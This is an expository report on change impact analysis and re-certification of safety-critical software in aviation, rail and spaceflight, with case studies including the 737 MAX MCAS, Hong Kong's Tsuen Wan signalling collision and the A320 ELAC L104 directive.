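### Keeping the original approval basis

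Version 7.3 can stay under DO-178B if it meets the usual conditions for modifying older software. Under the circular, if the developers use model-based development, object-oriented programming or formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), the FAA must also have accepted their process for that technique on an earlier certified project.

If the developer generates the new rudder code from a graphical model and has never done so on a certified project, it must bring all its processes up to DO-178C and use them for every modification, even though the change to the rudder is small.

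A developer that does this may declare the whole program equivalent to DO-178C, including the code it hasn't changed. A later customer should read such a declaration carefully, since engineers would have verified most of version 7.3 under DO-178B. The developer can't make the same declaration for unmodified tools, such as the one that measures how much of the code the tests exercise.

### Who acts for the regulator

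In the United States, any of these people may judge whether version 7.3 complies with the rules:

- **FAA engineers and inspectors**, who are government employees.
- **Individual designees**, specialists whom the FAA authorises to approve data in a particular field. Some work for the manufacturer and others are consultants.
- **Members of a company unit** under an organisation designation authorization (ODA), which allows a company's own employees to act for the FAA.

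Under the 2018 order, a suitably authorised designee can conduct desk and on-site reviews and approve the software for official tests. An FAA engineer may therefore never look at the code of version 7.3. The designee's decision counts as the FAA's, although a company pays the designee's salary or fee.

Under Part 21, the EU's regulation on aircraft certification, an approved design organisation must have its own engineers verify that a design complies. These engineers can't check data they produced themselves, and other staff monitor whether the organisation follows its procedures. All of them act for the company, which then declares to EASA that the design complies.

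The organisation can already approve minor changes itself, and EASA may let it approve certain major ones too, usually those similar to work it has done before. Version 7.3 would probably not qualify, because a failure of the rudder function could destroy the aircraft.

For other major changes, EASA decides which parts of the project to examine. It considers the novelty and complexity of each part, the company's record, and how critical the part is to safety. Novelty, complexity and the record indicate how likely the company is to miss a problem, while criticality indicates how much harm a missed problem could do. EASA might leave the company to check the code of version 7.3 and concentrate on the pilot's reaction time. It can do this only if the company's breakdown of the project includes the reaction time, and that depends on the impact analysis.

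### Reforms after the 737 MAX accidents

Delegation drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that involved new flight-control software. In December 2020, the U.S. Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which kept the delegated system but gave the FAA more control over it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes delegation as the standard way to certify aircraft around the world.

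Section 106 matters most for version 7.3. According to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, the FAA can't delegate certification tasks for safety-critical features such as flight controls until it has verified the human factors assumptions behind them. FAA staff would therefore have to check the assumed 4-second reaction time themselves. If they tested airline pilots in a simulator and some took 5 seconds to react, the rudder would reach 12.5 degrees, well past what the tail fin can withstand. The manufacturer could then require that this function never move the rudder beyond 9 degrees, and the developer would return to the requirements phase.

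Other parts of the Act have moved at very different speeds.

| Subject | Effect on changed systems | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors assumptions, section 106 | The FAA verifies them before it delegates | In force |
| Company unit members, section 107 | The FAA approves each member and can remove them | In force |
| Safety management, section 102 | Manufacturers need a formal system for finding and controlling risks | FAA rule of April 2024 |
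| Safety-critical information, section 105 | Manufacturers disclose it and keep it up to date, including for amended designs | Still a proposal in September 2025 |
| Changed products, section 117 | Clearer rules on when a change needs new certification | Committee recommendations of July 2026 |

The U.S. Code allows one exception to the FAA's approval of unit members. While the FAA considers an application, it may let the company appoint the member conditionally for up to 30 days. The company must already have a safety management system and reliable procedures for checking the member's decisions. The FAA told a House committee that Congress had since extended several of the Act's provisions and added annual training for unit members.

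The safety management rule covers manufacturers that hold both the design and production approvals for the same product, according to the Aircraft Electronics Association's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*. A company that only writes software for these manufacturers does not fit that description.

The disclosure rule could matter more for a release like version 7.3. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* proposed that manufacturers of large aircraft submit safety critical information for new and amended designs and continue to disclose it afterwards. The FAA (2024) says a separate rule, in force since September 2024, makes its requirements for system safety assessments more comprehensive and consistent.

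Progress on changed products has been slowest. The FAA set up an advisory committee in April 2024, more than three years after the Act. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends a standard method for identifying affected areas, in which the applicant repeats the search and checks that the list is complete. The method would help with version 7.3, which affects the tail fin without altering it. The FAA still has to decide whether to adopt it.

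### Arguments for and against delegation

Delegation gives the FAA access to expertise that it would struggle to hire, since the people who best understand a rudder program usually work for the company that wrote it. Manufacturers and their suppliers also produce more design changes than FAA staff could examine one by one. Congress has encouraged delegation, as Elias (2021) notes in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, although the 2020 Act repealed two earlier provisions that had pushed the FAA to delegate as fully as possible.

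Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that Boeing and the FAA had alternated weeks doing final safety checks on new aircraft since September 2025. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

That comparison covers only the final checks on individual aircraft, where an inspector can compare the finished aircraft with its approved design. Someone judging a new design has no such reference, so the result gives little reason to think that company staff and FAA engineers would agree about version 7.3.

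The most familiar objection is commercial pressure, as it is with in-house railway assessors. The Act makes it illegal to put undue pressure on unit members or give them work that conflicts with their duties. But in February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's unit members could still face retaliation, particularly through pay and layoff decisions, even after the company had reorganised the unit to protect them.

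Delegation can also cause specialists to miss information that spans their fields, even if all of them are honest. A flight-control designee might approve the faster rudder, while a structures designee would see that the tail fin was unchanged and a human factors specialist would see that the cockpit was too. Each would be right about their own field, but nobody would have compared the 4 seconds with the 10 degrees. Protecting designees from pressure would not fix this, since someone still has to look at the whole change.

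Penalties for false information help only a little. Since November 2025, the FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) has allowed the agency to withdraw an approval over a related error or omission, even an unintentional one. The agency first proposed treating such errors as violations, but industry groups argued that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The final rule is better for impact analysis than the proposal because an engineer who finds a wrong "not affected" entry after release has less to fear from reporting it.

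Delegating the comparison of code with requirements seems reasonable, since another engineer can repeat it and should get the same result. The regulator has more reason to review for itself the assumptions that connect software with pilots and the airframe. Section 106 requires this for human factors assumptions, but not for structural ones such as the 10 degrees.

### Security changes

A security analysis covers deliberate harm, so it can reach a different conclusion from a safety analysis of the same change. Suppose airlines load version 7.3 over a wireless link. The FAA's circular calls for protection against corrupted or incomplete loading. The loading equipment can provide this with a checksum, a number calculated from the file, because a randomly damaged file is very unlikely to match its checksum. But an attacker who replaces the file can calculate a new checksum, so the security analysis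 would call for something harder to forge, such as a digital signature.

EASA has included cybersecurity in its certification rules since January 2021. According to AIA's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report*, every change to a certified design must now be checked for new routes to unauthorised access, even if the aircraft predates the security rules.

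DO-326A, the security standard of the time, differed from other impact analyses because it started from the system as it was before the change rather than the change itself. It used the severity of a possible attack on that system to decide what evidence the applicant should submit. A spelling correction and a new internet connection in the same system could therefore call for the same documents. For an older aircraft, the severity might never have been graded, and the applicant could end up assessing other connected systems to determine it.

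AIA wanted the security analysis to classify each change and match the work to the change's nature and size. The standards bodies took up the task, and EUROCAE published the European edition, *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), with a revised section on impact analysis and a new questionnaire. During consultation on the draft, EUROCAE (2024) also identified a need for a minimum set of activities when a change introduces a security threat to a product certified without security requirements.

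The risk assessment in EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* combines safety and security analysis. The applicant identifies the paths an attacker could take, determines the safety consequences, considers the existing protection, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For version 7.3, the safety engineers would determine the consequences of a false rudder command, and the security engineers would judge how hard it would be for an attacker to send one.

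The FAA still handles these changes case by case. In March 2025, Honeywell applied to connect previously isolated systems on the Boeing 757-200 to outside networks, including the internet and satellite links. The existing rules didn't cover this, so the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) added requirements for that modification alone. Honeywell must protect the systems from unauthorised outside access, assess the threats to them, and give operators procedures for keeping the protection effective after later modifications. Because of those procedures, a later software release on the same aircraft may need a security check even if it is unrelated to the network.

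The FAA had published much the same conditions several times before. It proposed permanent rules in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), but by 1 June 2026 it had not sent a final version for White House review, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

### Spaceflight software

NASA gives some of its software a more independent check than DO-178C requires. Its Independent Verification and Validation Program, in Fairmont, West Virginia, works on the agency's highest-priority projects and on others that NASA selects. It chooses its own methods and reports outside the project's management. Its core funding comes from the agency, so a project manager can't save money by cutting the review. Its analysts concentrate on the software that could do the most harm, and the project's own engineers still have to verify everything.

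Commercial launches need an FAA licence, which is meant to protect the public and property, not the rocket or its cargo. Under Part 450 of the US launch regulations, the operator must apply to modify the licence if information that matters to public safety is no longer accurate. An update to the software that destroys a rocket when it strays off course could well require this, but an update to software that only points a camera at the payload would not, even if the mission depends on it.

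Part 450 also requires an internal review of safety-critical software in which nobody approves their own work, much like independent verification in DO-178C. But the operator is the first to judge whether a new version affects public safety, and if it wrongly decides that the version doesn't, the FAA may not hear about the change. Since November 2025, the FAA's ban on falsified records has also covered launch licensing, including cases where an operator knowingly leaves out an important fact.

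## Releases and changes that went wrong

Few published accounts explain why an impact analysis missed something. Investigators have explained this for a train collision in Hong Kong and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Regulators have ordered a remedy for an Airbus A320 that suddenly pitched down in 2025, but the cause is less certain. Three shorter cases concern a change request with no estimate of risk, a fault that had been in the software from the start, and an update that fixed one fault and introduced another.

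### Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line, 2019

At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided on a crossover at Hong Kong's Central station. The operator, MTR Corporation (MTR), was running a rehearsal with a new signalling system outside passenger hours. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. The regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), published its findings in *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

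In this system, a computer called a zone controller tracks the trains in its area and sets how far each one may go. Suppliers normally provide two, with the second fully synchronised so that it can take over at once. MTR wanted higher availability, so the contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, added a third.

Bad data could make both synchronised controllers fail in the same way. To protect the third from this, the designers copied most data to it every 100 milliseconds but left out six kinds, including the data that keep two trains from using a crossover at the same time. After taking over, the third controller had to rebuild the crossover data in three steps:

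1. Clear the space where it stores them.
2. Collect current information from the trackside equipment, such as how many trains are using the crossover.
3. Merge this with stored facts, such as the crossover's identity and the number of routes through it.

In July 2017 a programmer correcting the software made an error that caused the third controller to skip the merge. After taking over, that controller would have no data on the conflict zone at Central, so it could let two trains onto the crossover at the same time.

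The error went undetected for 20 months. MTR's first eight drills covered other scenarios, such as power cuts and train rescues. In the ninth, staff simulated the failure of both main controllers with 34 trains running. A train arriving at 19 km/h hit one leaving at 31 km/h, although the driver of the arriving train had pressed the emergency stop button. Service between Admiralty and Central stopped for two days, according to Tsang in the South China Morning Post.

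#### What the contractor's analysis missed

The design and change documents listed route requests, route authorisations and limits on train movement as data that the third controller would not receive, but they didn't mention the crossover data. Testers working from those documents had no requirement for that data to test against, much as the invented train software had no limit on braking delay.

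The contractor's risk assessment didn't fully cover the third controller, which differed from its standard product. Neither the factory tests nor the site tests included a full check of conflicting routes after both main controllers had failed, although the contractor had the means to run one. After the accident, investigators used the same software to reproduce the collision on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto.

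#### Who had looked at it

| Reviewer | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's testers | Checked several releases after July 2017 | Missed the error |
| Contractor, prompted by the assessor | Made extra checks from October 2018, mostly finished by 1 March 2019 | Missed the error |
| A separate software team at the supplier | Planned an audit for February 2019 | Hadn't finished when the trains collided |
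| Independent safety assessor, Arthur D. Little | Warned MTR in October 2018, February 2019 and March 2019 | Questioned the development process but didn't find the error |

The assessor, Arthur D. Little, did not believe that the system fully met international standards and thought the likelihood of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high. People had continued to find potential safety problems in the core software after it received its safety certificate.

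MTR responded by postponing passenger service for six months, but it continued the drills. The assessor's job was to judge whether the system was safe for passengers, not whether it was ready for trials with several trains. One of EMSD's outside experts, Roderick Smith, found that nobody had clearly told MTR that further testing was an unacceptable risk. A consultancy, TPD System Asia, found that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills.

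EMSD, the regulator, treats the coding error, the incomplete documents and the missing tests as established. It is less clear whether better reviews would have found the error. EMSD thought the unfinished audit might have found it, but its consultants doubted that.

MTR's own panel blamed the contractor's implementation errors. EMSD accepted that explanation but told MTR not to rely too heavily on the contractor. MTR agreed to have the assessor cover train testing and to simulate more situations. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reports that MTR had originally planned to start service in May 2018, but by November 2022 expected to do so in 2025 at the earliest.

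### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

Boeing made the 737 MAX change during development, before the aircraft was first approved. It still had to work out which parts of its existing safety assessment the change affected, and getting this right mattered more than in any other case here.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

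Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The larger movement made engineering sense because slower air produces less force on the tail, but it also meant that a false activation could move the stabiliser up to about four times as far.

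#### How Boeing assessed the change

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", not hazardous or catastrophic, and assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in a 2019 report. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots in the test therefore had an easier task than pilots facing the real fault.

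The limit on each MCAS activation also didn't limit the total stabiliser movement. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack after the pilots had corrected the stabiliser, MCAS could activate again a few seconds later. Assessing only one 2.5-degree movement would miss the effect of repeated movements, just as checking one software change against the spare processor time can miss the combined effect of several.

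The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated the system safety assessment or the hazard assessment as MCAS changed. Boeing also had not adequately reviewed or validated its design assumptions, or identified how the changes could add to the crew's workload. Information about MCAS was spread over many documents, which made the whole function hard to judge.

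#### Who knew about the change

The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020) found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training said they did not.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

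The FAA approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Congress also tightened the FAA's control over delegated work.

An updated assessment might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing's engineers could have replaced 0.6 degrees with 2.5 degrees throughout and still reached the same classification if they kept their assumption about pilots. Boeing generally assumed that pilots would respond to an unintended activation within about 4 seconds. There was earlier evidence against this assumption. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

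### The Airbus A320 and ELAC standard L104

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising near Tampa, Florida, pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation authority, BEA. The NTSB leads the investigation, which was still open in May 2026.

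Airbus suspected the ELACs built to the L104 standard. On 28 November 2025 it said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can change a value in a computer's memory, and designers guard against this by checking or refreshing stored data. If a new version checked a value less often, the same particle could do more harm, but Airbus did not report this in its statement, nor did the regulators in their directives.

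EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace L104 with the older standard, L103+, before the next flight of any aircraft in the configurations that Airbus had listed. Each aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

Even the list of affected aircraft was hard to settle under such pressure, and Airbus issued three versions of its alert in two days, the last to clarify which configurations it covered. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 A320-family aircraft on the US register might need the change, which would take three hours of work per aircraft. An aircraft with L104 didn't need the change if its other equipment put it outside the listed configurations.

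EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, replaced the emergency directive. It still bars L104 from the listed aircraft, but now allows airlines to fit either L103+ or any later ELAC that Airbus has made eligible. EASA also required airlines to amend the flight manuals of those aircraft within seven days of 22 July. The worst outcome the directive describes is an elevator movement that loads the aircraft's structure beyond what it can bear.

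| Statement about the event | How firmly it stands |
|---|---|
| The aircraft pitched down without a command | EASA and the FAA both state it as fact |
| It happened as one ELAC took over from the other | "Likely", from preliminary data |
| A malfunction of the L104 ELAC contributed | "Possible", from Airbus's preliminary assessment |
| Solar radiation corrupted the data | Airbus's explanation, which the directives don't mention |
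| L103+ has some protection that L104 lacks | An inference from the remedy |
| The impact analysis for L104 overlooked radiation | Speculation, since the directives don't describe that analysis |

EASA used the word "possible" in its emergency directive and kept it in July 2026, more than eight months after the event. The return to L103+ suggests but doesn't prove that something in L104 matters, because a regulator with little time may reasonably return to the last version with a good record before anyone understands the fault.

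The directives contain no information about who reviewed L104 before Airbus released it, so the A320 case is better evidence about what happens after a suspected bad release than about why a bad release gets through review.

### Hong Kong's East Rail line, 2020

In September 2020, MTR postponed a signalling upgrade on Hong Kong's East Rail line the day before launch. The South China Morning Post reported that a train might follow the previous train's route to the wrong station.

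Engineers at MTR and the supplier, Siemens, already knew about the problem. They had identified a correction for a later release, so both teams treated the matter as "resolved" for the time being. International Railway Journal quotes an investigation report that calls this judgement flawed. Siemens should have investigated fully, and MTR should have asked it to. The change request should then have stated how likely the fault was to recur and what harm it could do.

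The missing statement would have triggered escalation to senior people. Without it, the request only described something to fix, and nobody had a reason to ask whether trains could run safely in the meantime. Siemens later upgraded the software and removed the custom-built module involved. The new system entered service on 6 February 2021.

East Rail shows why Myklebust and colleagues advise teams to consider the risk of doing nothing.

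### A Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777, 2005

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing after take-off from Perth suddenly pitched up. Its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the crew received a stall warning before recovering.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the event to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with several accelerometers. One accelerometer had failed in 2001, and the software had excluded it from the calculations. When another failed in 2005, a software error let the unit use the first one again. The unit then sent false acceleration data to the flight-control computer and the autopilot.

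The error had been in the software since the original version, and neither testing nor certification had found it. Any later version that kept the same code also had it. Regression tests would have offered little protection, because they compare a new version's behaviour with the old version's, which was also wrong. A later version may still have made the error easier to trigger. The FAA ordered airlines to change the unit's software within a month of the incident.

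Impact analysis is based on the assumption that the baseline was sound. The only defence here would have been to test the software with two accelerometers failing in that order, and someone would have had to think of that test at the start.

### The 737 flight management update, 2026

A flight management computer plans an aircraft's route and guides the autopilot along it. In versions U14 and U14.1 of the 737's software, the autopilot can leave its vertical navigation mode if a pilot changes the programmed path after abandoning a landing. The aircraft then continues in a simpler mode for controlling pitch, according to Johnsson (2026), *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*.

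A Boeing presentation shows that U14.1 went into newly built aircraft in February 2022, with fixes for text messaging between pilots and air traffic control. WestJet, a Canadian airline, told Boeing about the fault after a test flight in November 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* reports that Boeing didn't tell other customers for nearly two years.

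In August 2026, the FAA was close to approving the largest 737 MAX model, the MAX 10. It had certified the smallest, the MAX 7, on 3 August (Pope, 2026, *FAA delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software*). A software fault became public on 26 September, and two days later FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford put the MAX 10 on hold. He said the delay would last "until we're satisfied that we don't have an issue here" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue*).

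GE Aerospace supplied the software. Bedford said the update corrected an earlier fault in vertical navigation but unexpectedly introduced a smaller one (鲍, *FAA叫停波音737 MAX 10认证，股价跌近7%*). None of the officials or companies has explained what the impact analysis for that correction covered.

On 2 October an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and receive "clear and unambiguous" indications. Boeing was to tell airlines how to recognise and handle the situation. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). In early December, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) predicted Canadian approval within weeks.

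The FAA's decision, like Boeing's original view of MCAS, relies on pilots noticing a problem and responding correctly. That reliance is easier to defend here because losing automatic guidance adds work but does not push the nose towards the ground. The FAA also plans to make sure foreign regulators know about Boeing's instructions, whereas many pilots were unfamiliar with MCAS before the first crash.

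### Comparing the misses

| Case | What changed | Type of miss | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuen Wan | A code correction for the third controller | An unwritten requirement, so no test covered it | Found by the regulator |
| 737 MAX | The reach of MCAS at low speed | An outdated safety assessment and an untested assumption about pilots | Found by several official reviews |
| A320 | ELAC standard L104 | Possibly an effect of the environment | Unconfirmed |
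| East Rail | A planned correction to a known problem | No estimate of probability and impact | Found by an investigation panel |
| 777 | Nothing that investigators blamed for creating the error | A fault inherited from the original software | Found by the Australian investigators |
| 737 flight management | A correction to vertical navigation | A new fault in the fix, then a slow warning to other users | The FAA confirmed the fault, but the analysis isn't public |

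These failures needed different remedies. A better search for affected work products could have helped Boeing, because someone had to recognise that a larger stabiliser movement affected the hazard assessment, the simulator tests and pilot training. It would have done little for East Rail, where both companies already knew about the problem. On the Tsuen Wan line, the contractor could have repeated every existing test without finding the error, because no test covered the situation in which it occurred.

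Several of the faults appeared when one part took over from another. The Tsuen Wan trains collided after a standby controller took over, the A320 probably pitched down as one ELAC replaced the other, and the 777's software went wrong after a second accelerometer failed. Backup equipment rarely runs, so its faults can go unnoticed through years of normal service. Analysis of a change to a system with backups should cover the handover, including which data the backup receives and which it must rebuild.

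#### What these cases can't show

These six cases can't show how well impact analysis usually works, because when an analysis catches a dangerous mistake, the developer corrects it and there is no accident to investigate.

Suppose 10,000 releases include six that go wrong, and five of those six had an incomplete hazard analysis. That looks damning, but it depends on the other releases:

- If 3,000 of the 10,000 had an incomplete analysis, 5 in 3,000 of these went wrong, compared with 1 in 7,000 of the rest. An incomplete analysis goes with about 12 times the risk.
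- If 8,000 had one, the figures are 5 in 8,000 and 1 in 2,000. The risk is only 1.25 times as high.

The accidents are the same in both versions. Nobody has published how many successful releases had incomplete analyses, so no one can say which version is more accurate.

Investigators also look much harder after an accident. EMSD held more than 65 meetings, examined over 250 documents and interviewed 106 MTR employees. With that much effort, they might well find missing requirements and untested situations in many systems that have never caused harm.

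The cases show that particular kinds of miss can happen, and sometimes how they got past several reviewers. A developer could also take each row of the table and ask whether its own process would have caught that miss.

### When going back is also a change

When a new release causes trouble, operators often want to roll back to the previous version. If anything else has changed since that version was replaced, this may produce a configuration that nobody has assessed, even though rolling back seems safe because the old version has a service record.

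Rolling back the A320's software involved other requirements. EASA specified acceptable part numbers for L103+, both for units that accept new software on the aircraft and for those that don't. Its July directive required changes to the flight manual so that pilots' instructions matched the computer. The directive also refers to two earlier ones that restrict which ELACs airlines may install, so an airline couldn't use just any older unit from its stores.

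Whether rolling back is practical for the 737 depends on the model. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US airlines had avoided the newer flight management versions for years because of various faults. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reports that Boeing returned to older software to keep delivering aircraft. But the MAX 7 and MAX 10 rely on the latest versions, so rolling them back would probably require new approval work. Rolling back also removes the newer version's corrections, which for U14.1 include the message fixes.

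Developers can draw a practical list from the train example. Suppose release 3.3 has been in service for a year and the operator wants to return to 3.2.

| What may have changed during the year | What the developer has to check |
|---|---|
| Track database | Whether release 3.2 can read it |
| Other software on the train | Whether it expects messages that only release 3.3 sends |
| Sensors or processors | Whether anyone has tested release 3.2 with the new parts |
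| Stored settings | Whether release 3.3 saved them in a new format |
| Drivers' instructions | Whether they describe how release 3.2 behaves |
| Known security weaknesses | Whether release 3.2 contains one that attackers now use |

Braking delay wouldn't be a problem if the operator went back to release 3.2, which requests the brakes sooner than 3.3, but the operator would again have to accept needless braking on wet rails.

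Rollback needs much less analysis if it happens quickly. If mechanics installed release 3.3 last night and nothing else has changed, reinstalling release 3.2 restores a configuration that the assessor has already accepted. The developer still has to confirm that the baseline matches, including any stored settings, and record the decision. After a year, previous use of release 3.2 is no longer enough to justify reinstalling it.

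An emergency leaves little time for this work. If the new release is clearly dangerous, the safest course may be to stop operating until someone has checked the old one, as EASA in effect required for A320s with passengers. EN 50716 requires a rollback procedure, but having one doesn't show that the rolled-back system is safe. Developers would do better to analyse the return to 3.2 while they are preparing 3.3, then review that analysis whenever the track database, the hardware or another program on the train changes.

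## Keeping approval up to date when releases are frequent

Suppose the train's supplier finishes a release every month and each approval takes five months. If the authority handles one application at a time, the supplier has to combine about five releases in each application. A correction that is ready the day after an application is submitted waits five months for the next application, then another five for the decision. Trains therefore run for ten months with a fault that the supplier already knows how to fix, even if the fault is dangerous.

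If the supplier submitted every release as soon as it was ready, five applications would overlap, and the impact analysis for release 3.5 would start from release 3.4, which nobody has approved. If the assessor then rejected 3.4, the analysis of every later release would lose its baseline.

Regulators can act much faster in an emergency, as EASA did with the A320. But EASA had airlines return to earlier software, which, unlike a new correction, already had approval and a service record.

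### What re-certification costs

Published figures mostly cover large upgrades. The railway ones below concern ERTMS, the European rail traffic management system, which includes ETCS.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 years | Authorising an upgrade to a trainset that already has ERTMS, including preparing documents for the assessors |
| 5 months | The part of an authorisation that ERA handles |
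| 8½ months | Upgrading one type of ETCS on-board unit in Austria to a later edition of the specifications |
| €400,000 per vehicle in 2022, up from €200,000 in 2018 | Updating the on-board system, including all the engineering |

The first two figures come from CER, the operators' association, which took the first from a 2025 survey. If ERA takes five months, other work takes between 7 and 43 months, so speeding up the agency would help only a little.

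The Austrian figure comes from a supplier's account, *Upgrading ETCS on-board units in an Austrian vehicle fleet* (Schuster and Mai), and shows what is possible when the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer work closely together. The cost figures are averages from a February 2025 European Commission study, as reported in Railway Pro's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU*. They don't separate approval from the rest of the work. In *Towards a simple single testing and authorisation process*, Coune (2026), speaking for companies that lease locomotives, attributes much of the expense to compatibility tests with the track equipment. Some countries require more than 30 of these tests.

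None of these figures gives the time or cost of approving a small software correction. Hodgson (2026), in *ETCS in an International Rail Freight Context*, lists "lengthy reapproval processes to implement small corrections" among a freight operator's difficulties, but doesn't say how long they take. At the company Borg and colleagues studied, impact analysis took an engineer an estimated two weeks a year, which suggests waiting causes more of the delay than analysis does.

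Re-certification draws similar complaints in other industries. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) is based on interviews with people who work with DO-178C or with Common Criteria, a security standard. Practitioners said re-certification cost too much and took too long, and they saw little value in a certificate that took longer to obtain than the product lasted. One described software that developers rebuild daily or even hourly.

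### Containing a change

A developer can save time by limiting how much of the system each change affects. Partitioning does this by giving each program on a shared computer its own memory and processor time. In *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software*, Rayrole (2017) explains that incremental certification has already reduced the unit of approval from a "module" (a computer with all its programs) to a single partition. He proposes reducing it further, to part of a program, so that a manufacturer could adapt the program for one customer without re-certifying all of it.

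A modular safety case divides the argument in the same way. The Industrial Avionics Working Group's process gives each block of software its own argument module, which lists what the block guarantees and what it depends on. A contract then matches one block's dependency with another's guarantee.

In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat tried this on Scania's fuel-level monitor for heavy vehicles. One block estimates how much fuel is left, and another warns the driver when the level falls below 7%. A simplified version of their contract follows.

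| The warning block depends on | The estimation block guarantees | Evidence that they match |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the fuel level | It provides the fuel level | The argument for the estimation block |
| Receiving it through a named port | It sends the value through a named port | An interface check and an interface test |
| A specified data format | The same format | The interface specification |

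If a developer improves the estimate and keeps all three guarantees, the argument for the warning block can stay as it is.

The process starts with a list of likely changes, so that the designers can draw boundaries around them. Jaradat and colleagues considered adding a display of how far the vehicle can travel before it runs out of fuel. To free processor time for the new calculation, engineers would move the low-fuel warning into the estimation block. They list six affected elements in three of the five argument modules, including the whole module for the warning. They leave out the estimation module, although that block takes over the warning and would seem to need a new guarantee.

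Although the researchers had anticipated the change, it spread because it removed the boundary that was supposed to contain it. Contracts work best when a change stays inside one block, but new features often move work between blocks.

A contract can also omit the property that matters. After the ten-reading filter, the speed would still reach the brake-request task through the same port and in the same format, so a contract like the one above would hold even though the speed arrived 0.45 seconds late. Jaradat and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 after its navigation software failed to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. Engineers had reused that code from Ariane 4 without questioning the old assumptions. A contract stating the largest value the code could accept would have given them a limit to check.

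In the fuel-monitor study, people made all the checks by hand, and the researchers didn't measure any savings. Dividing a system also has costs. In *ETCS on-board cost drivers, supplier's view* (2026), Villaro and Voss recommend adding only modules with a clear benefit. They also warn that a product variant made for one customer may need support for more than 30 years and that it adds testing, integration and assessment costs to every later development.

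### Analysing impact inside each sprint

Scrum is a way of developing software in short cycles called sprints, each lasting a few weeks. SafeScrum adapts it to safety standards. Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues, in *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software*, split the impact analysis in two, with a short analysis before work starts and the rest during the sprints:

1. Engineers make a brief analysis of a group of proposed changes.
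2. The team puts the requirements in a prioritised list, the backlog. It marks the safety requirements and links each functional requirement to any that it could affect.
3. At the start of a sprint, the team chooses items and works out their design. If a requirement or design could affect safety, the team resolves the problem before coding.
4. Developers typically write automated tests first, then the code.
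5. At the end of the sprint, the product owner, who decides what the product needs, reviews the result and revises the backlog. The team checks whether each revision affects the integrity level.
6. The Scrum master, who looks after the process, adds the findings to an impact report that grows with the software and goes to the assessor.
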